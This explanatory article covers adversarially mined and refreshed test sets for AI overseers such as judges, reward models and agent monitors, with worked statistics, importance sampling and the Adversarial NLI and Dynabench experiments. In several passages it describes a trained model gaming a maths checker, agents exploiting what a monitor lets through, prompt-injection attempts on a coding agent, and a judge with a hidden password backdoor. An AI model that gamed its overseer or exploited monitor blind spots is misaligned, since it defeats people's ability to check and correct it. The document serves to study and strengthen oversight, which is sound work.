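# Adversarially mined and dynamically collected test sets for AI overseers

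## What an adversarial test set for an AI overseer is

An AI overseer is a model that judges, scores or monitors the work of another model. Developers use overseers to mark answers, to supply the reward signal in training and to stop an agent before it takes a harmful action, mostly because models now produce far more than people can read. The usual way to test an overseer is to give it a sample of ordinary cases with known verdicts and count how often it is right. The builders of an adversarial test set instead search for cases that the overseer gets wrong, confirm that the overseer is at fault, and keep those cases.

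Suppose a judge reads answers to medical questions and passes or fails each one. On 10,000 ordinary answers, it gives the correct verdict 9,800 times. Fifty of the answers give advice that is sound as far as it goes but leaves out a condition that makes it dangerous for some patients. All 50 should fail, but the judge passes 48. If its developers fixed this weakness completely, accuracy would rise from 98% to about 98.5%. On a test of 1,000 answers, that difference is about the size of the sampling error, so overall accuracy would not reveal the weakness and would barely show that it had been fixed.

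Real judges do miss omissions. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven judges could pick the better answer in 139 hard pairs. The best judge overall was right on 76.3% of the pairs, but on only 36.7% of those in which the worse answer lacked a needed qualification. There were only 30 such pairs, so the second figure is rough (95% interval: 23% to 52%). Even so, two of the three weakest judges overall did best on these pairs.

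### Judges, reward models, monitors and their two errors

A judge gives a verdict on an answer or chooses between answers. A reward model gives a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. A monitor reads a record of what a model did, often as an agent working on someone's computer, and flags misbehaviour. Here, "overseer" means everything that shapes the verdict: the model, its prompt, its alarm threshold and any tools it can call. Changing only the threshold therefore produces a different overseer with different failures.

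An overseer's false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes as good, and a false alarm is a flag on good work. The more familiar term "false positive" is ambiguous because researchers use it for both errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers in training, uses it for rewarding a wrong answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor inside the company's coding agent, uses it for blocking a harmless action.

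Reducing one of the two errors usually increases the other, as happened with Anthropic's monitor. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which reconsiders only what the first stage flagged, cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of real overstepping actions that got through (cases where the agent did more than the user had authorised) from 6.6% to 17%. The harmless sample held 10,000 actions and the overstepping sample 52, so the 17% represents about nine misses and has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Harmless actions are plentiful, but a real dangerous action can enter a test only after it has occurred and someone has noticed and labelled it. Waiting for failures is therefore a slow way to measure false acceptance, which is a large part of the reason to search for them.

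The more common error depends on the kind of overseer. In one comparison cited by Gupta and Joshi, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a checker made of hand-written rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Overseers built from language models tend to err towards acceptance, though there are exceptions.

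### What an average leaves out

Accuracy depends on the mix of cases. If 97% of the answers in a sample are good, a judge that passes everything is right 97% of the time, but its false acceptance rate is 100%. Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, but the best-known judge benchmarks still report the raw figure first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) puts the resulting overstatement at 33 to 41 percentage points for each of 21 models.

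Chance correction does not help with the medical judge, whose failures are concentrated in one rare kind of answer, those with omissions. The relevant measure is the tail error rate, which is how often an overseer fails on rare or hard cases. For answers with omissions, it is 96%. Users might accept that if the judge only ever marks ordinary answers, since it lets through 48 answers with omissions in every 10,000 it marks.

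Developers could not accept this weakness once the model under oversight had some influence over which answers the judge sees. Suppose they train a model to win the judge's approval, and the share of its answers with the dangerous omission rises from 0.5% to 60%. The judge's accuracy falls to about 42%, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. Selection has a similar effect without any training. If a model drafts 100 answers to a question and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, a kind of answer that occurs 1 time in 200 will appear in about 39% of such batches, and will be picked whenever the reward model overrates it enough. An agent that chooses its own actions can also exploit its monitor's errors if it can work out what the monitor lets through.

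Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with a checker of mathematics answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They tuned the checker until it scored better on a fixed test, then trained a model against it. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the true quality of the answers fell, because the model had found outputs that contained no real answer but that the checker accepted. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that for any fixed average test error, there are realistic sets of training data on which a reward model can meet that error and still steer a model into very bad behaviour. The proof doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces such a reward model.

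Gupta and Joshi find that random mistakes by a checker mostly slow learning down, whereas wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger can ruin the training run, sometimes even when they are rare at first. For an overseer used in training, it is therefore useful to know whether a determined search can find a repeatable failure.

### How the search works

The adversary is the person, program or model that searches for test cases. It needs a definite target, so the first step is to choose an overseer and keep its prompt, threshold and tools fixed. The adversary then writes, edits, generates or filters cases and submits them to the overseer, sometimes seeing its verdict after each attempt.

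The next step is to check the label independently of the overseer. A trusted label is the correct verdict on an item, known from a source the overseer cannot see. The check matters because a search for disagreements between the overseer and the labels finds wrong labels as readily as wrong verdicts. If 1% of 10,000 items are mislabeled and the overseer is right 98% of the time, it will disagree with the label on about 296 items. On 98 of those, the overseer is right and the label is wrong, so about a third of the apparent failures are labeling errors.

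Cases that survive the check are called mined items, which are test cases kept because an overseer, or a model standing in for it, got them wrong. The fooling rate is the share of the adversary's attempts that become mined items. If an adversary submits 400 answers meant to be wrong to the medical judge, the judge passes 60, and doctors decide that 12 of the 60 were acceptable, the fooling rate is 48 in 400, or 12%. A more skilled or patient adversary would have achieved a higher fooling rate against the same judge, so the fooling rate doesn't estimate the judge's false acceptance rate in ordinary use.

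Selection also distorts scores on the finished set. The medical judge scores zero on its own 48 mined items by construction, so the set is informative only when someone runs another overseer on it, or the same one after repairs. Comparisons between overseers can also mislead if the errors of some of them determined which items were included. On a subset that Li and colleagues mined from their seven judges' errors, one judge trailed another by 11.3 points on omissions, but the gap vanished on the 139 pairs they built without reference to any judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) partly corrects for this. Its stress set holds 971 cases on which at most one judge matched the human label, and the cases used to test each judge depend only on how the other judges did.

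Developers use the failures to retrain or adjust the overseer, and the adversary searches again. This loop is older than AI overseers. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a platform to run it on language classifiers, with people as the adversaries. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a recent case involving the successor to the monitor described above. The safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a batch of those that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again, adding attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both batches fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks matter most, because an improvement on the shared batch alone could have come from patching those particular cases. Anthropic warns that 7% is the miss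 rate on these attacks, not on real traffic.

A fixed test set is built in one pass and keeps the same items after release. Its scores can be compared from year to year, but it becomes less useful as developers tune overseers against it. A refreshed set gains new items in rounds, usually mined against the current overseer. Its scores are harder to compare over time because both the test and the overseer have changed.

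### Where trusted labels come from

The easiest way to check an overseer's judgments is to use questions with known solutions. The tester hides the solution from the overseer, then compares the overseer's judgment with it. However, answer keys also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report faults in 11% of the reference solutions in one widely used coding benchmark.

When an output is code or anything else a computer can run, the tester can execute it and see what happens. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the rules of the task are themselves executable, so every output gets an exact reward even while a model trains against a deliberately weakened checker. Ordinary software tests are much less exact, and their results are trusted labels only for the properties they test. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of sampled tasks from a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker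 found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

Experts can label solutions that no program can check, but their work is expensive. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on what is wrong in most of the flawed ones. The experts judged only 222 of the 319 medical items clear enough to use. The notes make it possible to test whether a judge found the actual flaw, which is stricter than checking its verdict alone, since a judge can reject a flawed solution for an unrelated reason.

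The fourth source is planted errors. The tester starts with a correct answer and has a person or a model introduce an error, so the correct label is known from the start. Li and colleagues made 2,092 such items with four types of error, including omissions. The tester can choose the kind of mistake, but the difficulty depends heavily on who plants it. When a different model wrote the errors, judges scored up to 40 points lower, even though the errors were rated equally subtle.

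A second AI judge is a weak substitute for all of these. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for correlated votes, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. An adversarial set most needs the cases that all ten get wrong, and a vote among the judges would mislabel those cases. A model can still do the labelling if someone validates it. Huang and colleagues used a stronger model, compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples, and found almost complete agreement.

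### Testing the overseer and testing the model it watches

Many adversarial benchmarks resemble test sets for overseers but measure something else. In a test of a model, the adversary tries to make the model misbehave, and an overseer often scores the outputs. In a test of an overseer, the outputs already have trusted labels, and the tester checks the overseer's verdicts against them. Confusing the two can make the results of both unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines judges that decide whether an attack on a model has produced harmful output. Their average accuracy against human labels was 57%, so an apparent change in a model's robustness may only reflect a change in the judge's mistakes.

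Tests of a whole system raise the same difficulty. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its coding agent through planted instructions succeeded with the monitor on. With the monitor off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the perfect score is very weak evidence about the monitor. To learn how good the monitor is, a tester has to give it actions already known to be harmful, whether or not the agent would have taken them.

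Evidence on what such searches achieve comes from mathematical results on finding rare failures, experiments in which people write cases to fool a live model, and test items that models generate or filter. Other researchers train models to win an overseer's approval, or set up debates in which one side defends a false answer. Fewer studies compare mined failures with those that arise naturally.

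## What theory says about searching for failures

### What random sampling can rule out

The obvious way to learn how often an overseer fails is to draw cases at random from ordinary use and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is usually zero, but a zero still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the overseer fails on a share p of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples. So 300 cases without a failure put a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure.

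Estimating a failure rate takes far more random cases than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million random cases.

Testing an overseer takes even more outputs, because only bad ones can reveal false acceptance. If 3% of ordinary outputs are bad, someone has to correctly label 10 million outputs to collect 300,000 bad ones. Anthropic had 52 overstepping actions to test its monitor on. Even if the monitor had caught all 52, its true miss rate could have been as high as 5.6%.

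The bound also covers only the kind of traffic the sample came from. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) approximates real traffic by having the new model write the next reply in conversations from an earlier release. Even then, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

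### Why search finds failures sooner but gives no frequency

An adversary searches for failures, so it can find them far more often than random testing does. If each try has a 1% chance of fooling the overseer, an adversary who makes 100 independent tries will succeed at least once 63% of the time, because 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. If the same overseer fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary cases, a random sample of 100 will include a failure about 0.1% of the time.

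But the 63% depends on the adversary as well as the overseer. It would be the same whether the overseer failed on 1 in 1,000 ordinary cases or 1 in a billion, because the adversary never drew from ordinary cases. A successful search proves that a failure exists and gives developers an example to work from, but it doesn't measure how often users will encounter that failure.

Even the 63% depends on the tries being independent, and one adversary's tries tend to rely on the same idea. In the extreme case, 1 adversary in 100 knows a trick that always works, and the other 99 never succeed. The average success rate per try is still 1%, but each adversary's 100 tries succeed or fail together, so the chance that a randomly chosen adversary succeeds at least once is also 1%.

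How safe a model looks also depends on the number of tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them, and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen at small numbers of tries but less safe beyond about 1,000. A claim that one system is harder to break than another therefore needs a stated number of tries, because changing that number can reverse the ranking.

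Some direct evidence suggests that mined cases predict frequencies badly. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues used changes in scores on this set to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common after a new release. In the 13 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the mined prompts predicted the direction correctly 7 times, about as often as chance would. The simulation built on uniformly sampled traffic was correct 12 times.

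Thirteen comparisons is a small sample, and some of the simulation's forecasts were poor. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns for one misbehaviour, but the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. Representative sampling doesn't guarantee a good forecast, but the mined set had already lost most of the information about frequency when it was built.

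### Turning a search back into a frequency

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate a frequency from a biased sample. Whoever runs the search records how much more likely the search was than ordinary use to produce each case, and reduces each failure's weight by that factor.

In the earlier example of the medical judge, suppose the testers know that 0.5% of ordinary answers have omissions. They build a test of 1,000 answers in which half have omissions, 100 times the natural share, and the judge wrongly passes 480 of those 500. Each of these failures counts as a hundredth of a failure, so the failure rate in ordinary use is 4.8 in 1,000, or 48 in 10,000.

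Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any method of searching for misbehaviour can become an estimator in this way, as long as the ratios can be computed. This excludes most human adversaries, because a person who writes a subtly wrong answer cannot say how likely they were to write it or how likely it was to turn up in ordinary use.

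Importance sampling works well when the ratios are available. Wu and Hilton tested it on small language models with one to four layers, using artificial text as input. They estimated the probability that a particular token (a word or fragment of a word) would come next, choosing tokens whose true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They had first measured these probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. When each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, importance sampling gave the best estimates.

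A second approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail, without needing to find any failing inputs. It did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces a weakness in this kind of extrapolation to the assumption that parts of the internal activity are independent, which mostly leads it to overestimate how common rare events are.

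Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems. They wrote templates with blanks for names and numbers, each yielding about 100,000 problems. The ordinary distribution was a uniform draw from these problems. They began by sampling uniformly, then repeatedly shifted the sampling toward values that appeared in the failures. This worked because the failures clustered. On one template, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the search needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. Kim and colleagues excluded model-template pairs with too few failures, so the method still needs some failures to get started. The same procedure could test a judge on templated answers, but free-form answers have no predefined blanks to vary.

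Angell and colleagues altered a model's internals so that it misbehaved more often, sampled answers from the altered copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The resulting estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and an overseer, in this case an automatic judge that decides which answers are harmful. If that judge wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the false alarm rate would far exceed a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

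Their results also show that one such number may not hold when the request is reworded. They estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19% for the worst of 25 innocent rewordings.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid needing weights by approaching the failure in steps. They draw 1,000 random prompts, keep the 10% with the most extreme results, and generate variations that are at least as extreme. They then keep the most extreme 10% of those and repeat until enough prompts reach the target. Each step multiplies the probability by 0.1.

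In one run the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. After three steps, 33.5% of the prompts in the last sample produced an answer that long, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 prompts, while random sampling would need about 300,000 to measure a rate that low to within a tenth of its value.

The steps need a graded measure of how close each case comes to failure, which could be a reward model's score for a bad answer but not a simple pass or fail. The probability refers to an artificial distribution of prompts, which Eshra and colleagues build with a second, smaller model. When they swapped that model for another, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore offer the estimates for comparing models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

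### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that have not yet occurred. They estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on each test query. They can measure this probability even when it is far below 1%, either by sampling repeatedly or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad answer. They then use only the ten largest probabilities in the test to estimate how the largest would grow with more queries.

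Extreme-value theory, the part of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests how the success probability of the worst query grows with the number of queries. If that probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst query in 100 succeeds 1 time in 1,000, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 100, the exponent has gone from −3 to −2, a factor of two thirds. It should then be about −1.33 for 10,000 queries, which is a probability of 4.6%, and about −0.89 for 100,000 queries, or 13%. A developer whose worst query in 1,000 tests worked 1% of the time would therefore expect users sending 100,000 queries to find one that works about 13% of the time.

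Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts by using at most 1,000 queries to predict how bad the worst of up to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its top end was too low 72% of the time.

The forecast assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that adversaries don't adapt to what they see. The trend must also stay linear well beyond the ten points used to fit it, which the experiments checked over at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues explain that they avoided a stronger search because an optimiser can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

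Developers could try the same forecast on a judge, using the probability that it passes each bad output. Testers can estimate that probability by rerunning the judge if its verdict varies, but if the verdict is always the same, they get only zeros and ones unless they can see an underlying score. These experiments don't show how accurate the forecast would be, because they all measured models' behaviour rather than overseers' errors.

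### Mining errors in rounds

Developers usually measure failures in order to repair them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, work out how far repeated rounds of mining and retraining can go. Their theory covers any classifier that chooses between two answers, so it applies to a judge that passes or fails outputs. The loop runs as follows:

1. Developers fit a classifier to the current pool of cases. It gets at most a share ε of the pool wrong.
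2. Adversaries find the classifier's errors among all the cases of interest and return a fair sample of them.
3. Developers make a new pool by mixing, in equal parts, the original data and the errors from each round so far.
4. They fit a new classifier to the new pool, and the loop repeats.

At the end, the classifiers from all the rounds vote on each case and the majority decides.

If the fitting were perfect, three rounds would be enough. No classifier would repeat an earlier one's error, so no two of the three would be wrong on the same case.

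When the classifiers fit their data imperfectly, their errors overlap a little. If the original data resemble the cases of interest, the first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of those cases. Its errors make up half of the second pool, and the second classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of that pool, so it can repeat at most a share 2ε of the first classifier's errors. Both are therefore wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. Similar steps give 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are, so its error rate is at most the sum of these bounds, 11ε².

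When ε = 0.1, a single classifier is wrong on roughly 10% of cases, and the bound on the vote's error is 11ε², or 11%, which guarantees no improvement. Ignoring the constant 11 would give 1%. When ε = 0.01, the vote's bound is 0.11%, compared with 1% for a single classifier. If the original data differ from the cases of interest, the bound gains a term proportional to ε times the size of the difference, which can leave very little of the advantage.

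More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however developers weight the pools and the votes, the majority can stay wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases, which is 1 in 800 when ε = 0.1.

Suppose there are 800 equally common cases. Every classifier misses the same case, along with 19 others that change each time. The adversaries report that case in every round, but it is only 1 of the 20 errors in each batch. If the next classifier misses it again, that adds 5% to its error rate on that batch, which is within the 10% it is allowed. Since all the classifiers miss the case, any vote among them will miss it too.

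The underlying problem is that later classifiers can forget what earlier ones learned, because nothing in the procedure requires them to retain it. Each batch of old errors becomes a smaller part of the pool as the rounds go on. By the tenth classifier, the pool consists of the original data and nine batches of errors, each making up a tenth. A classifier that is allowed to get 10% of the pool wrong can fail on one entire batch, including cases that earlier classifiers had learned, and still meet the standard.

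The proof shows only that a bad sequence, one that stalls, exists. To see how often stalling happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop with small neural networks, in 100 runs on photographs and 50 on pairs of sentences. They used only items that one network had already classified correctly, so zero error was attainable. On average, the vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets. On the photographs, runs that resembled the proof's bad sequence by the fourth round tended to have more errors after 25 rounds (a correlation of 0.46). The simulations suggest that stalling is more than a theoretical possibility, though results might differ for a large judge.

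Developers can reduce the error further by treating a complete three-round loop as a single unit. They run one unit, collect the errors that its majority vote still makes, and mix these into the starting data for a second unit. They do the same for a third, and the three units then vote on the final answer. This brings the error to the order of ε³, which is 0.1% for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

A single unit achieves order ε², but on the cases that the first unit got wrong, the guarantee for the second is only of order ε. Their errors can therefore overlap on order ε² × ε = ε³ of cases, rather than ε⁴, and Shirali and colleagues prove that this design cannot guarantee anything better. The design needs nine classifiers and nearly as many rounds of searching, while the longest loop with human adversaries that they know of ran for 20 rounds.

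Most of the assumptions are optimistic. The adversaries see every kind of error the classifier makes and sample them fairly, whereas real adversaries find only the errors they think of. Data are unlimited, which rules out overfitting from reusing a test set. The developers fit every pool equally well, even as the pools grow stranger. The guarantees also apply to a vote among all the classifiers, so a developer who deploys only the newest one doesn't get them. These optimistic assumptions make the positive results harder to rely on, but they make the negative result more persuasive, since a loop that can stall under ideal conditions can presumably stall under worse ones.

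### Why wrong labels accumulate

The results above assume that every label is right. If some labels are wrong, they account for a growing share of the apparent failures as the overseer improves. Suppose a test of 10,000 items has 100 wrong labels, and the overseer makes 200 real errors on other items. A search for disagreements between the overseer and the labels returns 300 items, and a third of these apparent failures are false, much as in the earlier example. If the developers repair the overseer until it makes only 50 real errors but leave the labels unchanged, the search returns 150 items, of which two thirds are false. With 10 real errors, the false share would be 91%.

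A refreshed set accumulates the apparent failures from each round, including those caused by wrong labels. Suppose each round tests the overseer on 10,000 new items, 100 of them mislabeled, while its real errors fall from 200 to 100 to 50. After three rounds, the set holds 350 real failures and 300 false ones, so a perfect overseer would score 54%. To score much higher, an overseer would have to agree with some of the wrong labels, and training on the set would teach it to do so.

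Shirali and colleagues prove a general version in which a share δ of all cases has random labels. No classifier can do better than chance on these cases, so they keep appearing among the apparent errors while genuine errors become scarcer. If δ is larger than ε, the randomly labelled cases make up at least a fixed share of the pool for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Classifiers trained on such a pool can become unexpectedly bad at correctly labelled cases.

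Checking the labels of the mined items helps a great deal and takes far less work than checking everything. In the round with 50 real errors, only 150 of the 10,000 items need checking. A check that catches 90% of the wrong labels and discards no genuine failures leaves 60 items, 10 of them mislabeled. But once the overseer makes only 5 real errors, the same check leaves 15 items, and two thirds are again mislabeled. To keep that share from rising, the label check has to improve about as fast as the overseer does.

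Genuine disagreement among experts is harder to handle because there may be no correct label to restore. If doctors split evenly on whether an answer is acceptable, any verdict from the judge will contradict half of them, and the item will keep turning up as a failure.

### What a failed search shows

When a search finds no failures, either the overseer is sound or the adversary is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to expose weak adversaries, developed on image classifiers that other researchers had tried to protect against tiny, deliberate changes to a picture.

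For each picture, they kept most of the protected classifier and replaced its last stage so that some small change to the picture was certain to fool it. They then ran the original attack on the altered classifier. If the attack missed this planted weakness, its failure against the real classifier was little evidence that the real classifier was robust. They also ran a random search of similar length to check that the planted weakness wasn't trivial to find.

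The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the other two could also be broken. An attack that passes the test may still be too weak for the real target, because the planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

The same idea would apply to overseers. A tester could give a copy of a judge a known blind spot and see whether the adversary, without being told what the blind spot is, finds it within the usual search budget.

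Some failures are too hard for any search to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, yet it is easy to calculate how probable that code is. A judge with a hidden rule to pass any answer containing a certain long password would be just as hard to catch by searching. The rule would almost never cause a failure in ordinary use, but someone who knew the password could make the judge pass any answer.

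The 3/n rule does apply to a failed search, but more narrowly. None of the 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's coding agent succeeded with the monitor on. If the attempts were independent and of the same kind, we can say with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed at most about 0.4% of the time. The true rate could still be 0.1%, in which case someone who made 10,000 similar attempts would expect ten successes. The 720 failures set no limit on the success rate of a method that the testers didn't try.

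## Experiments with people writing examples that fool a model

Shirali and colleagues assume that a model's errors are sampled fairly, which is hard to achieve with real people because they concentrate on whatever earns a bonus. Since 2019, several teams have paid people to write examples meant to fool a live model, recorded how often they succeeded, and retrained the model on the results.

Examples written to fool a model can serve as training data or as a test. They are good training data if the retrained model does better on other material, and a good test if the scores reveal a weakness that matters or rank models correctly. A set of examples can be good for one purpose without being good for the other.

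### The Adversarial NLI procedure

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. If the passage is "the morning flight was full", the statement "the morning flight had empty seats" is false, while "most of the passengers were tourists" could be true or false. A judge does something similar when it checks whether an answer follows from its source.

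In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write statements that a model would get wrong. Each worker received a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After every attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label. If the model was right, the worker could try again with the same passage, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. Workers earned a bonus for confirmed successes.

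Two other people then labelled each statement that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer, the statement counted as a real failure. If they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie. Nie and colleagues discarded the statement if the writer and the checkers still disagreed.

After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the results and started again with new passages. The first model was BERT, a language model from Google. For the second and third rounds, they trained several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt. This kept writers from exploiting the quirks of a single copy. RoBERTa still got about 20% of the test items from those rounds right, below the 33% expected from guessing, so the writers had found weaknesses that the copies shared.

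The training data include attempts that the model got right, but the test contains only examples confirmed to have fooled it. Nie and colleagues also used some writers' examples only in the test, because a model can learn writers' habits instead of the task. Retrained models scored a few points lower on those writers' examples.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia passages only |
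|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts where the model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Attempts confirmed as model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Mean tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean time per confirmed error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |

The second row shows the fooling rate. Writers needed about 5.5 attempts per mined item in the first round and about 12 in each later round. The rate rose slightly in the third round, probably because that round added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides to the Wikipedia text used earlier. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate kept falling.

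The change between the first two rounds is only partly due to a better model. Doubling the number of tries allowed by itself raises the mean number of tries and lowers the fooling rate, because writers spend more attempts on passages where the model is hard to fool. The time per confirmed error fell in the third round even though the mean number of tries stayed the same. Pay also rose from round to round, which may have changed how hard people worked.

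The gap between the first two rows shows how much the label check matters. In the first round, 38% of the apparent failures were unconfirmed, and in the second and third rounds about half were. This rise is expected in theory, because doubtful labels make up more of what a search returns as real errors become rarer. Models trained on the unconfirmed items also did worse than models trained on the same number of confirmed failures, and in the later rounds they did no better than chance.

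The kinds of failure also changed between rounds. An expert sorted 500 items from each round by the reasoning they required. Numbers and dates mattered in 38% of the items from the first round but in far fewer from the third, while the share that needed outside knowledge rose from 53% to 63%. Writers may have tried other kinds of examples once retraining had fixed the weaknesses that were easy to exploit, though the new passages in the third round could also explain some of the shift.

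### Dynabench and the view from the writer's side

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench so that other researchers could run the same loop from a web browser. Writers see the model's prediction immediately and can inspect which words influenced it most. They can also explain why the model might have failed, and other people check the label. The first four tasks were NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

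MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs machine-learning benchmarks, later took over Dynabench and reported more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. It then combined Dynabench with DataPerf, a project on dataset quality, into one working group.

When Kiela and colleagues described the platform, OpenAI's GPT-3 was barely better than guessing on Adversarial NLI after seeing a few examples of the task. Untrained people trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa had thus written items that were also too hard for a much larger model, which none of them had tried to fool. Models have advanced so much since then that this result doesn't indicate how current ones would do.

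*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) describes writing questions to fool a model from the writers' perspective. The three researchers, all with postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing, wrote 100 questions on Dynabench for a competition. The answer to each question had to appear word for word in a short passage.

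The platform counted the model's answer as right if its word overlap with the writer's answer was above 40%. This rule missed some errors. For one question, the correct answer was a sequel to the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model named the film itself, and the platform accepted the answer because most of the words matched. The platform recorded 47 cases in which the writers fooled the model. The writers counted 55, after adding 10 errors that the platform missed and removing 2 false successes.

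The writers also adapted to the scoring. They noticed that the model preferred short answers, so they asked for the "full" location of a story and succeeded when the model left out part of it. They acknowledge that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably unhelpful for real use. A bonus or leaderboard that counts successes encourages such questions, because a contrived question that works counts as much as a realistic one.

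### What a set of fooling examples leaves out

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) objects to benchmarks built from examples that fool a model. A test set containing only examples that one model gets wrong leaves out the skills that model has mastered, even if the task depends on them. If the model is reliable with dates, the set will contain few questions about dates, and a new model could handle dates badly and still score well.

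Selecting questions that one model gets wrong also favors models that make different errors, even if they are no more accurate overall. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 candidate questions wrong, with no errors in common. On a test set made from the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%, although they are equally accurate on the full 1,000. Bowman and Dahl point out that developers could exploit this by training a new model only on data that the old one never saw, so that it makes different mistakes.

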